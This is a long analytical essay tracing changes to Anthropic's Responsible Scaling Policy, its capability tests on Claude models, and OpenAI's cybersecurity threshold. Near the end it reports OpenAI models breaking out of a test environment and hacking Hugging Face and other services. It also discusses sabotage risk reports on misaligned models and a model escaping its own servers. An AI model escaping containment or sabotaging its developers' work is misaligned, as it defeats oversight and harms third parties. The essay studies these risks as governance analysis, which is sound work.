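Some of the other changes came from a review of the policy's first year, in which Anthropic found several small breaches. It had finished one round of tests three days late and changed its autonomy tests without updating the policy. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged the added risk minimal and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. It doubled the interval between tests to six months, dropped the fixed margin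 and stopped naming specific tests in the policy. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called the new approach "more flexible and nuanced" and said Anthropic's commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards remained.

One change made the policy stricter by requiring Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. If it could not, for example because test results were ambiguous, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. This rule determined how Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.

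### Version 2.1 divides the thresholds

On March 31, 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* added a second weapons threshold and split the AI research threshold in two.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Required safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use CBRN weapons | ASL-3 deployment and security standards |
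| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme | Probably ASL-4 deployment and security standards, with details to follow |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security standard and an "affirmative case" about misaligned models |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, possibly more, and probably an affirmative case |

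Anthropic meant CBRN-4 to cover a model that could bring a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class state bioweapons team.

Anthropic defined AI R&D-5 relative to the rate of progress from 2018 to early 2024. It estimated that computing power for the leading models grew 4.2-fold a year in that period, that better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold, and that improvements made after the main training run were worth another threefold. Multiplied together, these give growth in effective compute of about 35-fold a year. A model would reach the threshold if it led to two years of such progress in one year, which is growth of 35², or roughly a thousandfold.

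The split reduced the security Anthropic expected to need for a model that could replace a junior researcher. Version 2.0 required at least ASL-3 security for either kind of AI research capability, but Anthropic expected to need protection against states as well, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration". Under version 2.1, it expected this only for AI R&D-5. There is a reasonable case for the change, since replacing junior staff is much less dangerous than a thousandfold gain in a year. It also meant that Anthropic no longer expected the nearer research threshold to call for security that, on outside estimates, no AI company had.

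Anthropic also dropped what was left of the 2023 promise. It wrote in the changelog that it had "decided not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations" before developing models at the level below. It explained that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into numbered levels, so it would instead reconsider the whole list whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards.

The policy still contained a stricter rule elsewhere about safeguards not yet specified. Anthropic would describe the safeguards for each threshold "at minimum before training or deploying any model that reaches that threshold". If a model had been about to reach CBRN-4 in 2025, Anthropic would have had to stop or specify the ASL-4 safeguards. Specifying them would have met this rule, but the policy's general commitment would still have required Anthropic to put adequate safeguards in place.

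### Version 2.2 narrows the insider threat

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4. It changed which employees the ASL-3 security standard had to prevent from stealing a model.

Until then, the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic now excluded everyone working for a foreign state, and all "sophisticated" insiders. It counted insiders as sophisticated, regardless of skill, if they had standing access to systems that process the model weights or could request temporary access. Among employees, the standard therefore still covered only those without such access, who were the least able to steal a model.

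Anthropic argued that the dangers behind ASL-3 did not call for stronger protection against theft. It said the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than through theft. It thought the few employees capable of theft did not change the risk much. At AI R&D-4, it was concerned that a model might sabotage work inside the company, which can happen without theft.

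The argument about AI research is sound, but the one about weapons has a gap. A single employee who stole the weights could publish them and give large numbers of people the unguarded model, so the number of potential thieves matters less. Anthropic had some protection against this, because employees needed a second person's approval to access the weights. But Anthropic narrowed the standard eight days before announcing that it had met it, which made it hard for outsiders to know whether it could have met the older one.

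### ASL-3 as a precaution

After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, Anthropic decided to build the ASL-3 safeguards early. The model was still below the CBRN-3 threshold, but it had improved on tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company wanted to have the safeguards ready before it needed them and to get practice in running them.

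The main protection against misuse was a set of "constitutional classifiers", AI models that read what users typed and what Claude answered, and blocked a narrow range of harmful material as it appeared. Anthropic wrote descriptions of forbidden, borderline and acceptable uses, had a model generate examples of each, and trained the classifiers on those examples. At first they covered only biological weapons. Slower monitoring systems looked for attacks the classifiers had missed, and Anthropic paid outside researchers to report universal jailbreaks. It expected to strengthen the classifiers against a new jailbreak within days or weeks. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need could get exemptions from some of the blocking.

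To protect the weights, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Besides the two-person approval rule, it allowed only approved software to run on company devices and required extra review of some code changes. It also began limiting outgoing data from the systems that hold the weights, though it called these limits preliminary.

Anthropic's policy stated that the company expected ASL-3 to require 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security or related tasks. In May 2025, the share was 5.2 percent. The classifiers added a "moderate" amount of computing to each use of the model and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Williams and Freund note that Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, emphasised how much effort ASL-3 had taken.

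Some evidence suggests that the classifiers worked. Without them, Claude Opus 4 responded safely to 98.4 percent of clearly harmful requests in tests with tens of thousands of prompts. The ASL-3 safeguards blocked every harmful answer when Anthropic reran the biology prompts with them on. Those were simple one-message requests, however. In more determined attacks, outside testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic said it knew how to fix.

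Under the 2023 wording, such a finding might have delayed the release, because it required the expert testers to fail. The 2025 standard required that attackers be "highly unlikely" to get such help consistently and that Anthropic repair any breach quickly, but it set no number of hours and no pass mark. The newer standard was more realistic, since no filter is perfect, but it left more to the judgment of Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided whether the company had met it.

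Even so, this is the clearest case so far of a company building a demanding safeguard before its own rule would have required it to stop. Anthropic described ASL-3 in September 2023 and had it running 20 months later. It kept the option of removing the protections if further study showed that Opus 4 did not need them.

### The tests on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic set out its evidence in a system card, the report it publishes with a major model. The card covered Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which stayed at ASL-2.

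In the most informative weapons test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 percent, or 2.53 times as high. Anthropic had decided that a factor of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Every participant's plan still contained critical errors.

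Opus 4 was below the threshold, but Anthropic concluded that it was too close to rule out CBRN-3. Anthropic was right, because the groups were small and each average had a margin of error of 13 points. If the internet-only group had scored 22 percent instead of 25, the factor would have been about 2.9, which is above the threshold.

The table gives some of the other results.

| Threshold | Test | Line for ruling the threshold out | Claude Opus 4 |
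|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Two long virology tasks | Below 0.5 (above 0.8 suggests the model has passed) | 0.83 and 0.72 |
| CBRN-3 | Bioweapons questions | Beats experts on fewer than 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| CBRN-4 | Unusual problems in engineering harmless organisms | No clear line; about the same as Sonnet 3.7's 0.41 | 0.45 |
| CBRN-4 | Six computational biology tasks | A separate line for each task | Clearly below on four |
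| AI R&D-4 | Small versions of Anthropic's own research projects | Below 0.6 | 0.355 |
| AI R&D-4 | Staff survey on whether it could replace a junior researcher | Fewer than half say yes | 0 of 4 said yes |

Anthropic wrote that it had confidently ruled out ASL-4 capabilities, but the biology evidence for this was thin. On one of the six computational tasks, half of the two new models' outputs scored above the lower line, as did a substantial number on another. Anthropic pointed out that models could get some high scores by finding published answers, which is not the skill it was trying to measure. It also had a specialist spend two days trying to get help designing new weapons. The specialist found Opus 4 about as capable as Sonnet 3.7, which was well below the threshold.

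One test had no clear cutoff. Its designers expected human experts to score about 10 percent, which Sonnet 3.7 had already far exceeded. Anthropic acknowledged that comparing each model only with the one before it could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which a series of small steps hides the crossing of a threshold, so it did not count the result as strong evidence.

Anthropic had stronger evidence that Opus 4 was below the threshold for AI research. The model did well on some tasks, speeding up one piece of code more than 70-fold, but fell well short of the threshold on others. It made a small language model train three times faster on average, compared with four times for an expert. Its compiler for an unfamiliar programming language passed 64 percent of the basic tests and 9 percent of the advanced ones, and the threshold was 90 percent. On the suite of research projects, it scored lower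 than Sonnet 3.7, which had scored 0.440. Anthropic suspected this was partly because it had tuned the instructions for the older model, so Opus 4's true ability may have been higher, though probably not by enough to reach the threshold of 0.6.

Opus 4 came closer to the easier checkpoint. It succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts at a data-cleaning task, or about 33%, above the 20% threshold. Anthropic said the test was no longer useful for ruling out capabilities. The model completed an average of 16.6 of 42 difficult software repairs, below the 50% mark.

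Anthropic was unsure whether Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold and assumed that it had, at a time when the ASL-3 safeguards were ready. It was less unsure about CBRN-4, for which the required safeguards did not exist, and concluded that the model had not crossed that threshold. The test results alone could justify both decisions, since Opus 4 was much closer to CBRN-3 than to CBRN-4. But only the CBRN-4 finding could have stopped the release, and it rested on weaker tests.

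### The charge of loosening on approach

On the day of the release, the online publication Obsolete ran *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, which accused Anthropic of abandoning its 2023 promise about ASL-4. The company was now treating a model as ASL-3, but its policy did not publicly define ASL-4.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After publication, the company added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", which are tests that would show a model approaching a threshold. It said the current policy contained no such evaluations.

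Anthropic was right that it had defined the thresholds, and it had tested Opus 4 against them. But it had still not specified the safeguards, which its 2023 announcement had also promised, so it did not keep the promise as most readers would have understood it.

The word "quietly" is only partly fair. Anthropic stated plainly in the policy's changelog that it had dropped the commitment, but the summary on its website mentioned only the new commitment to reconsider the thresholds.

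Obsolete also asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson disagreed that Anthropic could change its policy "at any time" and pointed to the company's formal amendment process. That process may prevent hasty changes, but it gives outsiders no veto.

The broader charge, that Anthropic loosened its requirements as its models approached them, is largely accurate. Between October 2024 and May 2025 it removed the self-copying trigger, widened the escape clause, lowered the security it expected to need for automating junior researchers and excluded the most dangerous insiders. Anthropic gave reasons for most of these changes, and some are good. A company learns more about a danger as it gets closer, so one would expect even an honest policy to change somewhat. But nearly all the changes to the safeguards loosened them, which is less reassuring.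 The main exception, the rule that put the burden of proof on Anthropic, led it to apply ASL-3 to a model that might not have needed it.

### Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and the affirmative case

Anthropic repeated its ASL-4 and autonomy tests for Claude Opus 4.1, an update to Opus 4. In the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, it acknowledged that confidently ruling out AI R&D-4 was "becoming increasingly difficult". In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said such decisions required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

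The difficulty was foreseeable, because a test can rule out a capability only while models fail it, and Opus 4 had already passed one of the two checkpoint tests. When Anthropic introduced the staff survey in 2025, it suggested that asking researchers how useful a model was might work better than building ever more realistic tasks. That may be true, but researchers' opinions are harder for outsiders to check than test scores, and the researchers work for the company whose obligations depend on their answers.

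If Opus 4.6 had crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have needed ASL-3 security, which it had, and an affirmative case. An affirmative case is a written argument in which the company identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing goals their developers did not intend, and explains how it has reduced those risks to acceptable levels. The case would draw on evidence about what the model can do and whether its goals match its developers' intentions, and on protections such as monitoring.

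Anthropic did not write an affirmative case, but it published something close to one, a sabotage risk report. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It released a public version of the first, on Opus 4.6, on February 10, 2026. The reports were meant to reduce Anthropic's reliance on subjective judgments about the threshold. Whether a model is slightly above or below the threshold matters less if the company examines the danger of sabotage anyway.

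This was a sensible response to weak tests, but it was somewhat at odds with the policy's own rule. Anthropic was supposed to treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show otherwise, and it was now admitting that it could hardly do so with confidence. Treating Opus 4.6 as having passed would not have stopped development, but it would have turned a voluntary report into a required argument that the risk was acceptable. Anthropic would also have had to confirm that the model was far enough from AI R&D-5, a threshold that required security Anthropic did not have.

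Anthropic never had to take that step. On February 24, two weeks after Anthropic published the sabotage report, version 3.0 of its policy removed the AI R&D-4 threshold and, as Williams and Freund note, the commitment to write an affirmative case.

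## February 2026: Anthropic withdraws its implied pause

The loss of the affirmative case mattered less than the loss of a sentence in the policy's summary. The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. That implied Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were late, unless a competitor's conduct let it use its escape clause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has no such sentence. In most circumstances, the company may now train and release a model without the protections it thinks the model needs, as long as it publishes an account of the risk and its reasons for going ahead.

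### What Anthropic promises alone

Anthropic split its old list of requirements into two columns. One lists what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do, and the other lists what it thinks every leading developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
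| Help expert-backed teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Apply safeguards of ASL-3 strength to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near SL4 |
| Sabotage important work in ways that make a later catastrophe much more likely | Describe the model's abilities, tendencies and monitoring in Risk Reports | A strong argument that models will not do this |
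| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams | Pursue moonshot security projects, log and analyse all critical AI development, test models for unintended goals, and get outside review of Risk Reports | Strong arguments covering attackers backed by leading states, malicious insiders and misaligned models, probably with security near SL4 |

Anthropic cut requirements for protections it would have had to build next, but, as Williams and Freund stress, it did not lower any protection it already had. It had expected to need ASL-4 security at its highest thresholds. Williams and Freund equate that level with SL4, which now appears only in the industry's column.

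In its recommendations, Anthropic asks for a strong argument that the risk is contained instead of listing controls, because it had found such lists "overly rigid" for future models. This standard fills the blank left at ASL-4 and can adapt to whatever safeguards turn out to work, but someone has to judge whether the argument is persuasive. Anthropic conceded that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. It thought third parties with authority over all the leading developers should judge, but no third party has that authority.

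Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to keep even the promises in its own column. For automated research, Anthropic wrote that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

### When Anthropic would still delay

Two conditional requirements remain in an appendix on competitors. Both concern a "highly capable" model, one that meets the old AI R&D-5 test of compressing two years of AI progress into one. Under the first, if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This delay ends if Anthropic loses its lead. Under the second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will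 delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither rule covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. If Anthropic and two rivals were all a few months from automating AI research, and one rival had poor safeguards, nothing in the appendix would require Anthropic to wait, because it wouldn't be clearly ahead and its competitors wouldn't all be careful. A delay would also be hardest to bear in this situation.

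Under the old escape clause, Anthropic had to meet a requirement unless a rival's carelessness excused it. Now it has no requirement unless it can establish that it is well ahead or that all its rivals are careful. It will rarely be able to establish either, since companies can't inspect each other's unreleased models or security, and Anthropic acknowledged that it would often lack the information. The default therefore matters more than the exceptions, and it has changed from stopping to continuing. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, described this part of the policy as a signal of intentions more than a solution to the coordination problem.

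Anthropic makes a weaker promise about safeguards it could match at similar cost. If a competitor adopts one that is significantly better, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

### Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic replaces the pause with a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report covers all its public models and any internal model that poses significantly more risk than those. It always covers internal models used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Including internal models is an improvement, because a company can use its most capable model for months before releasing it. For each danger, Anthropic has to assess the risk that remains after safeguards, discuss whether it has crossed a threshold and whether it meets its own industry recommendation, and explain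 why it believes the benefits justify the risk.

A Risk Report can therefore conclude that the danger is high and that Anthropic will proceed anyway. If Anthropic proceeds partly because rivals' models pose similar dangers regardless, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When that reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

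Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete text, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The company called this an experiment because no established organisations do such work. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to hire them, and that until then it will be "grading its own homework".

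The Frontier Safety Roadmap relies on the embarrassment of missing public goals. Anthropic sets dated goals, reports whether it has met them, and says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it can't reach it. One goal was to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks in the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outside researchers Anthropic pays to report jailbreaks. Anthropic had only moderate confidence of achieving this by January 2027, and missing the date would not have delayed a model. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on October 6, 2026, after comparing an automated system with the results of bounties it ran from April to September. The work is useful, but Anthropic designed and graded the test itself.

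### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic published its reasons on the day version 3.0 took effect. In 2023 it had hoped that, on reaching a threshold, it would put its own safeguards in place and then use the evidence that the threshold had been reached to persuade other developers and governments to act. It already suspected that no single company could implement the later safeguards alone, and was counting on governments to help by the time it needed them.

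The thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected. Its models came close to some of them without clearly passing, and a company that is unsure about its own model has a weak case for asking others to act. Karnofsky noted that more than nine months after activating ASL-3, and despite a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. The ambiguity is well supported, but it weakens the case for thresholds as a public alarm more than as a rule for the company. Anthropic's rule for doubtful cases was to assume that the model had crossed the threshold, and it activated the ASL-3 safeguards on that basis. Version 3.0 also depends on thresholds. Chris Painter of METR, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), worried that without a tripwire the danger might rise gradually, with no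 single moment that sets off alarms.

Governments also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Karnofsky pointed out that the policy dates from a few months after prominent scientists first warned publicly of catastrophe, when the prospects for strict regulation were about as good as they have ever been. By 2026, American federal policy favoured competitiveness and growth. Anthropic counts the laws in California, New York and Europe among its policy's successes. Only Europe's laws come close to forbidding a developer from continuing without adequate safeguards, so the claim that governments acted slowly fits the US federal government better than the EU.

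It also treats political will as if Anthropic had no influence over it. Williams and Freund argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, the company should push for it harder than it has. I.M.J. McInnis, a forum commenter quoted by Mowshowitz, accused Amodei of publicly disparaging a pause for years and thought Anthropic should now call for one loudly. The company has since moved some way in this direction. In October 2026, it added a plan to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

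Anthropic's claim that it could not supply the higher safeguards alone relied on RAND's finding that SL5 was not yet possible. That finding gives the claim limited support, because the standard Anthropic reassigned to the industry is SL4. Karnofsky, who was more exact about the obstacle, said the company's leadership saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the higher thresholds within two years. He himself saw no plausible way to protect them from state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic wrote its 2023 rule for cases like this, where the capability would arrive before the safeguard. His account shows that the rule was about to become burdensome, which doesn't by itself justify dropping it.

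Anthropic's case therefore depends mostly on competition. It argued that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the outcome. It acknowledged that this had "not yet arisen". Like Google's similar argument about security, the argument is strongest while several developers are about equally advanced, and it is circular if each of them waits for the others. A careful developer that relaxes its safeguards to keep up also becomes less careful, which weakens the case for wanting it to lead.

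The old escape clause already dealt with reckless rivals. As Mowshowitz points out, it let Anthropic follow a rival past a threshold, whereas the company is now willing to go first. A company whose only worry was falling behind could have kept both the requirement and the clause. Karnofsky conceded that it would not obviously have been a mistake to wait until Anthropic needed the clause before introducing the new policy. But he thought the change was urgent because staff had to choose every day between safety work they could finish and work towards a standard they could not reach.

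Williams and Freund also think a lone pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have prompted a collective response. Karnofsky expected it to make Anthropic look deluded in the current political climate and to help its rivals recruit and raise money. He added that a competitor who proposes a draw is most believable when winning. No leading company had tried a lone pause when they wrote, so there is little evidence for either view. Karnofsky thought a lone pause might be right in some future circumstances, but he doubted he could specify them well enough to promise one.

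That left the ASL-4 safeguards undefined. Anthropic could have defined them so loosely that it already met them, and it deserves some credit for refusing, since few outsiders could have proved the definition inadequate. Williams and Freund see three other options: pausing and falling behind, keeping the rule and invoking the escape clause, or dropping the rule and explaining why. They prefer the last, partly because a company that relied on the clause would be tempted to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. Anthropic faces the same temptation under version 3.0, since it can make that argument in a Risk Report. In practice, Anthropic proceeds without SL4 whether it drops the requirement or defines it away. But if it drops the requirement, the standard stays in print and Anthropic has to report how far short it falls.

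Karnofsky's most distinctive complaint was that a tier requiring a long pause distorts a company's judgment. If declaring that a model had crossed a threshold meant pausing for years, staff had every reason to conclude that it hadn't and to write risk assessments arguing for that conclusion. He expected franker reports from people who didn't face that consequence. This is plausible, but any rule with consequences creates the same temptation. One remedy is to let someone else make the judgment, as Congress did when it had the Environmental Protection Agency decide whether carmakers really lacked the technology. Anthropic instead removed the pause and kept making the judgment itself.

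### The charge of a broken promise

Oliver Habryka agreed that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he objected, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that it was still a promise. He recalled Anthropic employees telling him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound the company. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. A commenter called aysja argued that people had expected Anthropic to adjust the details, not to remove the if-then structure that was the point of the policy. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected fundamental changes to a first attempt and would never have agreed to a policy in which only the details could change.

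The clearest written evidence is an old exchange with Hubinger. When someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and suggested that the critic had not read the policy. After version 3.0 came out, he said he had been describing where the lines were, not promising that Anthropic would never move them. He added that his case for such policies had always depended on governments turning them into law. Because that had become extremely unlikely, he said, people should put less faith in the idea.

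His 2023 essay supports what he says about the role of government. But the pause in Anthropic's own text did not depend on legislation. A reader told that its conditions were very clear would not have guessed that the most important one was whether the company's leaders still agreed when the time came. Habryka had set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause, and after the rewrite the market's probability was about zero.

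Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, was also critical, though he considers version 3.0 an improvement. He said he felt something like grief for the spirit of the original. He accepted that the 2023 text and many employees' statements had made the commitments look much more ironclad than they were, and he called this poor judgment, including on his own part. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had asked whether Anthropic used that impression to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary rules while governments were still considering stricter ones. Thomas granted that the impression had helped with recruitment, but thought the early policies were meant to make regulation more likely.

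Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break a rule, but still held it responsible for breaking its word. He argued that the old commitments were enforced only by the anger people would feel if Anthropic broke them. A missed goal provokes much less anger. He expects rivals' misconduct to serve as an excuse for almost anything, and he reads Anthropic's remaining promises as statements of intent. He said a long pause in which Anthropic gives up something important would prove him wrong. His test could be applied to a real case in November 2026, when Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

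Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance at the research organisation GovAI, began with a negative view of the change and ended with a more favourable one. They still think Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the pause. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever stop, and the escape clause had always made the commitment conditional, so they considered the loss small. They saw gains in the Risk Reports and in a Roadmap with concrete steps, where before there had been an undefined ASL-4. They would have liked more promises that put little burden on Anthropic, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals, or board approval before the release of models above a certain capability. They also fear that other companies will copy the withdrawal without the disclosures.

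The history of ASL-3 suggests that the loss may be larger than they allow. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something much like the old policy, because the work needed help from many teams with other priorities. The threat of a pause can evidently change what a company does even if the pause never comes. He responds that the pressure worked because the ASL-3 filters were ambitious but achievable, while security against states was so far out of reach that it distorted planning. The Roadmap is his attempt to keep the useful kind of pressure. He said it was an open question how strong that pressure would be compared with a rule that could stop a launch.

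### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. It addressed pausing in version 3.1, on April 2, explaining that it had always been free to pause and was only stating this more clearly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still includes the wording that the company "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in cases the appendix on competitors does not cover. The policy names no capability or missing safeguard that would lead Anthropic to consider a pause. Any company is free to pause, so the wording mostly corrects the impression some readers had that version 3.0 ruled it out.

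Version 3.2, released four weeks later, constrained the company more by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. A review no longer requires both a highly capable model and a heavily redacted report.

In May, version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Under version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could give significant help. Now it must be able to stand in for one of the few hundred or so specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. That standard is harder to meet, but the weapons no longer have to be far more damaging than COVID-19, since comparable damage is enough.

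Anthropic had the most trouble with the threshold for automated research. Under version 3.4, a model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9²).

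Anthropic decided in July that the doubling must be in overall progress. If AI tools sped up research dramatically while other sources of progress ran out, leaving the total rate level, the model would not meet this test. The company reasons that such a trend might simply continue, and it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. This position is coherent, but it allows a developer to depend heavily on AI for its research before the threshold applies, unless the replacement test applies first.

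Version 3.4 also reduced the group that must see an unredacted Risk Report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, and it required Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted the public version. Version 3.4 was still current on December 2, 2026, according to Anthropic's policy page.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Six weeks after adopting version 3.0, Anthropic withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model attributes the decision largely to this ability. On April 7, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme giving selected organisations that maintain important software access to the model for cybersecurity work only, so that defenders could use it first.

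Anthropic had no safeguard that would let the public use the model's other abilities while keeping these from attackers. It wrote that it was developing the necessary protections for later models, and then released one of them in two forms. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 as a version for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk tasks in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and is available to a small number of trusted partners.

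No rule required Anthropic to keep the model off the market, although the sequence looks just like a conditional requirement at work. Anthropic said in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Version 3.0 of the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Version 2.2 had none either and, as Williams and Freund note, only listed cyber operations as a capability under assessment, so the old policy would not have kept the model off the market on these grounds.

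The assessment that the policy did require gave no reason to hold Mythos Preview back. Anthropic judged that catastrophic risk remained low, and that the risk from new biological or chemical weapons would stay low even after a general release, though with substantial uncertainty. It was more hesitant about automated research. The model had improved faster than the previous trend, which Anthropic attributed to causes other than AI-accelerated research. It concluded that the model was below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

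Supporters of version 3.0 can fairly say that Anthropic held back its best model when no rule required it to, but this is weaker evidence about pauses in development. Anthropic had put an early version into wide internal use after a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, its first such review. The decision in April did not stop it from using the model or training a successor. Anthropic gave up sales to the general public but kept its competitive position, which it had said it could not give up alone.

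That early version went into internal use on February 24, the day version 3.0 took effect, which made some observers suspicious. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, and Thomas said that similar drafts had been widely visible inside the company for at least three months, so it was not a sudden response to the model. However, Mowshowitz confirmed that the board had approved the changes only "very recently". Had version 2.2 still applied, Anthropic would have had to either write the affirmative case or show that Mythos Preview was below the AI R&D-4 threshold, which it had struggled to do for the weaker Opus 4.6.

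The release also led to a dispute over one of the new reporting duties. When Anthropic publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, it must publish a discussion of how the model changes its view of the risks. It published this discussion in the system card on April 7. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that this was late because launch partners had been using the model well before that date. Anthropic could answer that public deployment began when about 40 more organisations got access on the day of the announcement, a distinction the post calls unprincipled. Anthropic revised the rules for these discussions in May, but its duty still begins when it "publicly" deploys a model.

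## July to October 2026: OpenAI nears its Critical tier

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public even though its policy had no threshold for hacking. OpenAI's policy had a Critical threshold for cybersecurity, at which the company had to halt development until it had specified the missing safeguards. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached that threshold. On September 1, it announced that Astra had reached the threshold and that the safeguards were good enough for release.

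### What counts as Critical

OpenAI's 2025 definition is somewhat easier to meet than the one from 2023. A model now qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, rather than in all software. It can also qualify by carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal. OpenAI feared that one person with such a model could hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own. The danger to its own systems helps explain why Critical safeguards have to work during development as well as at release, since a model that can break into well-defended computers may also be able to escape from the ones it runs on.

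OpenAI had almost sixteen months to specify safeguards for its Critical tier before it needed to. It also had some warning, because in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, one tier below Critical. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices met new laws in California and Europe, much as Anthropic had done. OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and said that some of its internal practices went beyond what the law required. If the instruction to halt development is one of those practices, regulators may have had no power to enforce it.

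### The first pause followed a break-in

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). Astra was not involved. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then checked each project before letting it resume.

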